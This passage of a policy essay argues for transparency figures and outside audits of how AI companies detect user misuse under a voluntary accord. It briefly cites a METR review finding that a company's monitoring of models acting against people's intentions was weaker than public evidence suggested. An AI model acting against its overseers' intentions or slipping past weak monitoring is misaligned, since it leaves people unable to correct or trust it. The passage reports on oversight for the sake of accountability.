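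High reporting thresholds make sense for a state emergency office, which couldn't do much with millions of reports about spam and stolen passwords. But the thresholds leave companies to decide how to handle nearly all the misuse they find. A simple addition would be to require yearly figures on bans by type of violation, referrals by country, successful appeals and detection rates in outside tests. Companies could provide these figures without publishing anyone's conversations.

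The accord's auditors could do some of this work if the standards include it, and there is good reason to want an outside view. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report about models acting against people's intentions. After seeing examples withheld from the public, it came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That review was not about misuse by users, but outsiders know even less about how well the companies detect such misuse.

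An auditor of misuse monitoring would need access to flagged conversations, cases where staff decided not to act, and test accounts. This access raises the privacy problem again, but the auditor could see redacted cases first and request the full text only for a small sample. The companies will choose and pay these auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The accord is voluntary, so it imposes no fine on a company that hires a weak auditor or misses the deadline. But if the company misled customers about the audit, a state could sue it under consumer protection law, as Virginia and Oregon have done over Grok.
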